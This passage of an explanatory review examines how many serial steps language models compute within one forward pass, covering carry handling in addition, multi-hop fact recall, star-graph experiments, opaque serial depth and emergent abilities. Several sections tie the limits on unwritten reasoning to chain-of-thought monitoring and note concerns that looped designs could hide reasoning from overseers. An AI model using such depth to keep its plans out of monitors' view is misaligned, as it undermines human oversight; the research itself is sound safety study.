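c₃ = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀).

A circuit can compute g and p for all columns at the same time, because each column's g and p depend only on its own digits. The carry formulas contain these signals and no other carries, so the circuit can then evaluate all the carries at once with one level of AND gates and one level of OR gates. In 457 + 543, the last term in each formula is true, so all three carries are 1.

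Adding longer numbers takes more gates, and gates with more inputs, but no extra levels. Addition is therefore in TC0, and the arguments that some tasks need ever more layers do not apply to it.

A transformer could use the same idea. To find the carry into a column, an attention head could pick out the nearest column to the right that does not add up to 9. If that column adds up to 10 or more, there is a carry. In principle, this takes the same few layers for 50-digit numbers as for three-digit numbers.

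### What trained models do with carries

To test whether their circuits pass on carries, Baeumel and colleagues started again from 347 + 231 = 578 and gave the units circuit its activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 sends a carry to the tens column. If the units circuit had passed on this carry, Llama 3 8B's answer should have moved towards 582, but it moved mainly towards 572. Similarly, when they gave the tens circuit its activations from 347 + 482 = 829, which has a carry to the hundreds column, the model favoured 528 over 628.

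This counts against a chain in which the units circuit computes its digit and then passes a carry to the tens circuit. It fits better with a parallel method, in which the model computes each carry directly from the two original numbers. But the researchers selected their neurons using sums without carries, so the circuits may leave out the neurons that handle carries.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives this gap more weight. According to its review, no study has found a mechanism that both changes a digit correctly and updates the resulting carry. The known circuits might therefore be incidental to how models add. The paper also notes that although probes can detect carries, this does not show that the model uses that information.

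Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest a specific method. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its last layer as it wrote the answers. The vectors there varied smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

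A weighted sum is another way to find every carry without going column by column. It suits a transformer well because attention already computes weighted averages, but it requires precision. For the thousands digit, the sum Φ is exactly 1 in 457 + 543 and 0.999 in 457 + 542, and the model has to distinguish the two to get the first digit right. Each additional digit makes the smallest possible difference ten times smaller. The "generate" and "propagate" signals avoid this problem because each is either yes or no.

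Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. We would expect this if the model rounds a slightly noisy estimate. In that case, more layers would help only if they made the estimate more precise or allowed a different method.

The correct digit can be partly present inside the model even when it writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums chosen so that the model got the first digit wrong half the time. Probes on the last layers could still read the correct first digit with over 90% accuracy. Probes on early layers could not, even though the two original numbers were already easy to read there, so the probes weren't just doing the addition themselves. The researchers think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. Many of these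 mistakes therefore probably don't come from a lack of layers.

### Looking one column ahead

A language model writes the leftmost digit first, although that digit may depend on a carry from the far right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied this problem in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token. The researchers trained probes on the models' vectors just before the models wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. The probes could read the answer's tens digit notably better than its units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

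One proposal is that, when a language model writes a digit of a sum, it looks only at the next column to the right to decide whether to add a carry. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, the model adds a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it adds none, and if they add up to 9, it guesses. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the model adds a carry and correctly starts its answer with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so a model that ignores the units column is as likely to start its answer with 3 as with the correct digit, 4.

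The models' mistakes followed this pattern. They did well on sums in which the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry, and poorly when that column's digits added up to 9. They did poorly whether a carry came into that column, as in 246 + 155 = 401, or not, as in 256 + 142 = 398.

The paper calculates that this rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, because only one of the 19 possible column sums is ambiguous. Gemma scored 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But the calculation treats the 19 sums as equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that followed the rule and guessed in those cases would get about 95% right. Both of Gemma's scores are higher, which suggests that it makes some use of the units column.

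The rule becomes less reliable when there are more numbers to add, because carries can be larger. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous, and the predicted accuracy falls to 87.8%. Both models' measured accuracy fell similarly as more numbers were included, though it was somewhat below the prediction for sums of eight or more numbers.

A noisy carry potential would produce many of the same mistakes, because Φ for the hundreds digit is very close to 1 in both 147 + 255 (1.02) and 256 + 142 (0.98). The two explanations predict different results for sums such as 149 + 149 = 298. The tens digits there add up to 8, so the one-column rule gives the right answer, but Φ is 0.98, so a noisy estimate could easily be wrong.

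Llama 3 8B shows that the problem depends on how text is split into tokens. It writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and probes can read all three digits just before it does so. A six-digit answer takes two tokens, so a carry may have to cross from the second into the first. The model did well when the carry started right beside the boundary, as in 111,721 + 111,435. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts in the tens column and passes through hundreds digits that add up to 9.

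The model uses the same 32 layers for every token, whether the sum is easy or hard, so the number of layers is unlikely to explain the failure. A more likely reason is that training requires the model to work out all the digits of the token it is about to write, but not those of the one after. The paper did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

Token boundaries can also misalign the columns of two numbers. If a model groups digits in threes from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 567 stays whole. Earlier studies cited in *The Lookahead Limitation* found that grouping from the right improves arithmetic, and that single-digit tokens work better than other schemes for simple sums.

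A model that writes the answer backwards doesn't need to look ahead, because each forward pass needs only the carry from the previous column. Maltoni and Ferrara found that a small network learned much faster when it wrote its answers this way.

### Multiplication

Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine products of single digits, which a network can compute all at once. Adding them up is harder, because the middle column contains three products of up to 81 each and its carry can be as high as 26, compared with 1 when adding two numbers. Two yes-or-no signals per column are no longer enough. But circuits with majority gates can add many numbers at once in constant depth, so the depth needed for multiplication doesn't have to grow with the number of digits either.

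In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented long multiplication as a graph of intermediate results and called the length of its longest path the "reasoning depth". This is the depth of the school method, and other methods can be shallower. In their tests, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew.

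Researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The training added no layers, so a lack of depth can't explain the model's earlier errors on the sizes it learned.

Maltoni and Ferrara trained a much smaller network, with six encoder and six decoder layers and about 700,000 parameters, to multiply numbers up to 127, written in binary. After training on three quarters of the possible pairs, it correctly multiplied nearly all the others. It needed about 250 passes through the training data, compared with fewer than 50 for addition.

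They believe that the network turns the digits into a single quantity, calculates with it, and converts the result back into digits. Levy and Geva object that errors from this method would mostly be close to the correct answer, whereas large models get scattered digits wrong. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns a small network trained only on arithmetic.

*The Shape of Addition* explains mistakes in addition better than mistakes in multiplication. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplication in small language models and found that errors did not cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. The paper suggests this is because the models also have to produce several partial products and add them up. Qwen models often produced a wrong digit that was still correctly odd or even. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern.

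Some features of how transformers learn addition also appear in multiplication. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers trained to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit learned the digits of the answer largely independently.

Small models can also learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and put a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to store the carry into the next digit. The spaces gave it more positions to compute in without adding layers. According to the paper, this result is consistent with studies that found no systematic carrying in large language models, because ordinary training data never required those models to learn it.

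## How many steps large language models take without writing them down

A question whose second part depends on the answer to the first is a better test than arithmetic of how many serial steps a large model can take in one forward pass, because a network can in principle add two numbers of any length in a few layers. In 2024, large models often failed such questions at the second step, or hop. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can manage four or five hops, still far fewer than the dozens of layers in a typical large model.

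### Combining two facts

A model can complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in two steps, first identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling his mother's name. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for both steps inside language models. For the first step, they tested whether a prompt that referred to Wonder only through the song strengthened the model's internal recall of him. For the second, they tested whether the model used what it knew about Wonder to complete the sentence.

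A correct answer does not prove that a model took both steps. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" because it has often read that name near Johansson's, or because it is a common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in any document in several large collections of training text. For some questions they also checked Google Search. On the remaining questions, the best models succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question require two steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

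In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) also ruled out shortcuts, but by inventing facts, so that no earlier document could contain the combined answer. They then fine-tuned models on these facts (trained existing models further on a small set of new examples). Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine two of the facts if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they succeeded when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed completely when they had learned the facts separately. Each model had the same number of layers in all of these tests.

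### Two and three hops in 2026

By January 2026, some models could combine facts they had learned in ordinary training. A typical two-hop question is "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died?" A three-hop question might require the model to work out a year from the atomic number of gold, identify the actor who won an Oscar for a film from that year, and give the actor's birth year.

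| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, no model in the test did much better than guessing.

The questions join facts that rarely appear together, so a whole chain is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The questions also avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

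Models had to reply with the answer alone. Google provides no setting that turns off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so the testing program supplied the start of the reply and marked the answer wrong if Gemini returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning it, which would make its scores too high.

The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The filler, which the model does not write, gives it more positions to compute in but no more layers. Gemini's accuracy on three hops nearly doubled with filler, so a lack of layers was not what had stopped it from answering the extra questions.

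The scores also fall more gradually than a fixed limit on depth would suggest. If Gemini had a 60% chance of completing each hop after the first, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the 34% it achieved. But the same chance would give about 22% for four hops, well above the actual result.

### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. The models were instructed to answer in their first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

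Four of the questions form a series. The simplest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Answering it takes three lookups: from Belgrade to the inventor, from the surname to its length, and from that number to the element. The other three questions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out first.

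| Starting point | Lookups | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" instead of Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three. These rough figures come from a small, informal set of questions, some of which a model might answer without every hop. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Neither model could decode a short message in a letter cipher from one example.

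Early evidence suggested that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two to three minutes for earlier models. Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, but came to think this unlikely after the model did well on newly invented questions. However, human solving time is a poor guide to the number of hops. Subramani thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong.

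### Finding the right branch of a star

To answer a multi-step factual question, a model has to recall each fact as well as follow the chain. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the need for recall by putting every link in the prompt. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point.

For example, three branches might run from point 5: one through 2 and 9 to 4, one through 7 and 1 to 8, and one through 3 and 6 to 0. The task is to name the first point on the way from 5 to 8. The prompt lists the links in random order and the numbering is random too, so 2, 7 and 3 look equally plausible, and a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. The model can find the answer by working back from 8 to 1 and then to 7, or by following all the branches outwards at once.

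Xu and colleagues count a branch of m points as m steps because they include the last link back to the centre. The answer is only m − 1 links from the target, so a three-step task involves following two links. They left out two-step tasks, which an induction head can solve with a single lookup.

They trained each model on branches of one length and gave it only the final answer as a target. To compare tasks with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score,

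skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A model passed at a given number of steps if guessing had less than a one-in-100,000 chance of matching its score for at least one of five values of k, from 2 to 10.

| Model | Layers | Training graphs | Most steps learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 8 | 100,000 | 3 |
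| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 100 | 5 |

The researchers trained the small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned the others. The larger models improved more at handling additional branches than additional steps. With ten branches, the small transformer could not solve even three-step tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly.

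OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it with prompts alone and with its hidden reasoning switched off. It passed at five steps without examples and at seven with three solved examples in the prompt. The five-step figure is probably too low, because at six steps without examples GPT-5.4 still scored above chance for all five numbers of branches, with skill between 0.10 and 0.23. None of these five results passed the strict test on its own, since each came from only 100 graphs, but it is very unlikely that all five were above chance by luck.

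The small transformer failed at four steps with 8, 16 and 32 layers, and making it wider or adding attention heads did not help. Following the three links in a four-step task takes only about four layers, even at one link per layer.

The training curves show that the small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the central point, which made it as accurate as guessing among the branches. On three-step tasks, its accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On four-step tasks, it began to memorise the training graphs instead, and its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

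The larger models' results were erratic. Qwen3-32B learned five-step tasks with four and five branches but failed with two and three. GPT-4o learned them with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four. A task with fewer branches does not need more layers, so these failures look more like chance variation between training runs than a limit on what the models can compute.

Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would raise the limit, partly because models drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the branches get one step longer. This sharp drop is weak evidence, because Yao and colleagues found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, so one extra step could be enough to cause failure if the amount of data stays the same. Xu and colleagues also gave their larger models much less data, so the table does not show what each model could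 learn from the same number of graphs.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

Earlier studies of similar tasks seemed to contradict one another. According to Xu and colleagues, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found that transformers completely failed to learn to plan ahead on star graphs. But Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long searches, and these models handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single forward pass.

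Xu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing discovering a method from executing it. A network can execute a method if some setting of its weights carries out all the steps, but to discover the method, training must also find those weights. As in Mușat's experiments, training on final answers alone does not reward a partial method. When the training data mixes searches of different lengths, the shorter searches reward the partial method, and each increase in length requires only one more repetition of it.

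The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from testing models on longer branches than they trained on. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but Qwen3-32B stayed above chance at up to eight steps after training only on five-step tasks. GPT-4o did too, and the paper's results section implies that it reached nine, although the abstract gives eight as the limit. A model that can carry out eight steps after training on five must have enough layers for eight, so direct training fails for another reason.

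Writing out the steps removed almost all of the difficulty. When the target included the whole path back from the end of the branch, the Qwen models learned tasks of up to 20 steps within about 20 training updates. The small transformer solved most of these tasks but failed in a few cases with many branches.

The researchers then taught the small transformer to write out the path and gradually removed the written steps, starting with the first. On graphs with two branches, it could then solve six-step tasks without writing any steps, whereas before this training it had failed at four steps with the same eight layers. With three or more branches, it still failed at four steps, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of such a small network.

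Execution has limits too. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer branches, they often named a point that was on the correct branch but too far from the centre. This accounted for 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently started back from the target and stopped too soon. We would expect this if the network stores a separate copy of the operation in each layer it uses, because training on three-step tasks would not teach the spare layers to perform the extra steps that longer tasks require.

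Xu and colleagues think their results support monitoring chains of thought, a safety method in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If models can't discover long methods without writing them down, their plans should remain visible. But the limit applies to models trained on problems of a single length with only final answers. Ordinary training data contain both short and long problems, which may work as a curriculum. Small networks trained with a curriculum got much further than any model in Xu and colleagues' main experiments.

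### How much computation fits between two tokens

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also motivated by monitoring, published a measure called opaque serial depth. It counts the elementary operations in the longest chain between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

Formally, the number of steps a large language model takes without writing them down is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of answers. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on its depth by counting the operations in the network as designed.

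Their simplest example has one input, two layers of four neurons each and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. This takes two operations.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time, adds the products in two rounds of pairs and sets negative results to zero. This takes four operations.
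- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but leaves negative numbers alone, which takes three.

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network has only two hidden layers and an output layer.

For Gemma 3 27B, the same kind of count gives

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the second term is 340, so text length contributes only about 3% of the total of 11,662. Doubling the text adds just 20 operations. The total is about 2.6 times that of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, which has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters.

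A larger model can have a lower opaque serial depth than a smaller one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer. An automatic count gave a depth of 4,096 operations for an example mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the gap is because the example has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

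Changes in design can raise the figure much more than changes in size. If a model passed internal vectors that nobody could interpret from one reasoning step to the next, instead of readable tokens, all the steps would count as one long chain. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by about a thousand. If the model also had a permanent memory that people could not read, the depth would have no fixed upper limit, because the model could keep building on earlier hidden results.

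Looped models also gain depth by running the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives two examples with published weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so each token passes through 192.

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on serial computation, so it doesn't measure how many reasoning steps a model will actually take. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so its opaque serial depth averages about 190 elementary operations per layer. Most of these are the multiplications and rounds of addition in a single lookup.

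### Why models use so little of their depth

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. In the star-graph experiments, it learned five-step tasks and could carry out eight-step ones, which require following seven links. Following one link per layer, plus one layer to pair the tokens, takes about eight layers. Four would be enough by Sanford and colleagues' formula for doubling. Recognising the right direction along each link may take a few more layers, but most of the 64 would still be left over.

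For star graphs, the best-supported explanation is that the networks fail to learn the method during training. The same networks can follow longer chains if they learn them from written steps, and sometimes if they learn shorter chains first. This can't be the whole explanation for ordinary language models, because some follow two or three links on one question but fail on similar questions with different facts.

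Where the facts are stored may be part of the reason. A layer can look up only what its own weights contain. If a fact about Stevie Wonder's mother is stored in layer 15 but the model identifies Wonder only in layer 20, the model can't use the fact in that forward pass unless a layer after 20 holds a second copy. So a model could have many layers left and still be unable to take the next step.

Results from January 2026 fit this idea. Claude Opus 4.5 could recall two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, and add them 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy by itself, but here the model can't begin until it has recalled and added both numbers. The models also did better at recalling several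 numbers at once and adding them than at following a chain with the same number of facts.

Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained a table of the possible answers for each hop. With the tables and the question repeated several times, it correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Later layers can read a table in the prompt as easily as early layers can. But the model also does not have to recall the facts when they are in the prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of where they are stored.

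How well a model knows the individual facts also matters. Opus 4 scored 31% on one set of two-hop questions and 52% on another set about more familiar facts. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, so familiarity doesn't explain every difference between questions.

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra can often manage four or five hops with at most twice the depth of GPT-4, which answered fewer than one in ten two-hop questions.

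Subramani suggests that looping helps because a second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in early layers. In the example above, a model that identified Wonder in layer 20 could use layer 15 again on the next pass. This would explain why a modest increase in depth could bring a large gain in hops. Raschka thinks better training methods and data are the main reasons for Astra's overall performance. Comparing Astra with earlier models cannot show how much looping contributed, because OpenAI changed the training and the design together. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same data, one with looping and one with the same total depth but separate weights in every layer, and ask both the same multi-hop questions.

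## Whether depth explains sudden jumps in ability

A minimum depth could make an ability appear suddenly as models grow, but it probably doesn't explain the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition, one of the first such jumps researchers noticed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports how each size did on 2,000 sums of two random numbers below 1,000, with 50 solved examples in the prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

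| Parameters | Layers | Width | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 80.4% |

Accuracy stays below 1% for the first six models, then climbs to 8% and 80%. Depth increases at both steps, but so does width. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI also trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, with about a 13-fold increase in the last step.

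A shortage of layers does not easily explain why the largest model's accuracy depended on the prompt. It got 34.2% of the sums right with no examples in the prompt and 65.5% with one. The model had 96 layers whatever the prompt, so it had enough for at least 80% of the sums even when it solved only a third of them.

Many of the sums also had no serial part, because they involved no carries. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so about 17% of the sums (0.55³) had no carry in any column. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8.4% of all sums right. Even if all its correct answers were to sums without carries, it got about half of those sums wrong.

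Accuracy on some tasks also increased between models of equal depth. On two-digit subtraction with one example, it rose from 3.9% to 11.5% between the models with 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, which both have 32 layers.

### How scoring can create a jump

According to Wei and colleagues, nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the reported jumps probably come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

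accuracy = p^L.

When an answer has five tokens, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 50% to 90% raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 59%. Most of that increase comes as p approaches 90%, so accuracy seems to jump suddenly.

We can run this calculation backwards to get GPT-3's accuracy on each digit from its scores on whole answers. For a three-digit answer, the accuracy on each digit is the cube root of the accuracy on the whole answer.

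| Parameters | Whole answer right | Each digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

This rise is gentler but not smooth. The same calculation gives 11% for the smallest model, about the same as guessing. Accuracy per digit therefore rises by only about 10 percentage points while the number of parameters grows more than 50-fold, and then by 23 points when the number of parameters roughly doubles.

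The calculation is rough. About half the answers have four digits, and accounting for this would raise the three figures to 31%, 54% and 95%. GPT-3 splits large numbers into tokens in unpredictable ways (*Language Model Behavior*, 2023), so it doesn't write one digit at a time. Accuracy per digit also varies between sums. If it were always 93%, the largest model would get about 75% of four-digit sums right, but it got 25.5%.

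Accuracy per digit is also an all-or-nothing score, because a digit counts only if the model ranks it above every alternative. The probability of the right answer is a smoother measure. If that probability rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, the model has improved a lot but still gives the wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) used a measure of this kind, the loss on the correct answer, and found that arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

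The same paper describes "phases of learning". When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models gave George Washington the highest probability for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. So models' behaviour can change qualitatively even when their average loss changes smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored each answer by the number of tokens they would have to change to correct it, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also used more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts can seem incapable of the task if the test has too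 few questions.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five produced apparent jumps, and some of those gave no partial credit. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right choice.

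The GPT-3 test is weaker than it looks because OpenAI offered access to only four model sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on addition began to climb. It is hard to tell a bend in the accuracy curve from a smooth rise without measurements between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Thresholds that remain under any score

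Mușat considers the existence of minimum depths a very strong argument against the idea that emergent abilities are a mirage. A transformer with fewer layers than his theorem requires cannot follow every chain of a given length, and more lenient scoring does not change that.

This is correct for a task of fixed difficulty, as long as the theorem's two assumptions about attention hold. But it does not show that any reported jump was of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the jumps reported so far were probably artefacts of scoring. They do not deny that large language models could have emergent abilities, so a proof that depth thresholds exist does not contradict them.

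Depth could not have caused a jump between the GPT-3 models on Mușat's task. Their text window of 2,048 tokens holds a chain of at most 1,023 links, and even the smallest model has enough layers to follow that many by doubling. Depth is even less likely to explain a jump in addition, because adding longer numbers need not take more layers.

A network with too few layers may still be right on many inputs, so whether its score jumps when it gets the missing layer depends on how well it can do without that layer.

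### Jumps without added layers

Abilities can also appear suddenly when depth stays the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss in predicting text instead of by their size. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even if one was larger and the other had trained on more data. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value, whether the scores were smooth or all-or-nothing.

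If a smaller model can gain an ability by training on more data, it already had enough layers. Du and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence against depth thresholds within the range of models they compared. It is also consistent with GPT-3, whose larger models had a lower loss. However, knowing the loss at which an ability appears does not explain why it appears. The comparison kept the data, the tokens and the general architecture fixed, so it does not show that two models with the same loss but very different shapes would have the same abilities.

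Ability can also jump when the amount of relevant training data passes a threshold. Yao and colleagues' 12-layer network went from failing four-hop questions to answering all of them when they doubled its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found something similar in a released model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

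| Share of MMLU questions in training | Results across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All runs at about 25% or more |

Guessing scores 25%, so a run near 0% had not learned to answer in the right format. The number of layers was the same in every run. With 10% MMLU questions, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 25% or more every time. Someone who compared one run of each size might have concluded that learning the format requires a larger model, although many runs of the smaller one learned it too.

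Training on suitable data can also improve arithmetic without adding layers. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on numbers split into their digits. It did well on four- and five-digit sums, which GPT-3 mostly got wrong. GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers, half as many as the largest GPT-3, so GPT-3's errors need not come from a lack of depth. Splitting numbers into digits may have given Calculon extra forward passes, since it had more tokens to write. But the split format did not help GPT-3 when the researchers only showed it examples in the prompt, so the training mattered too.

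OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for all 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. But *Language Model Behavior* reports that how well models do arithmetic is closely related to how often the numbers appear in ordinary text, so the amount of relevant data probably also affected GPT-3's scores.

### Chance between training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. Developers set both with a number called a seed, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities. Zhao and colleagues argue that this variation explains many sudden jumps. In their view, each model either learns the ability or doesn't, and the probability of learning it changes gradually with size.

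Suppose 10% of training runs succeed at the smallest of three model sizes, 50% at the middle size and 90% at the largest. If a developer trains one model of each size, the first success has a 10% chance of coming at the smallest size, 45% at the middle and 40% at the largest. The graph will usually show a sudden jump, but where it appears depends partly on luck.

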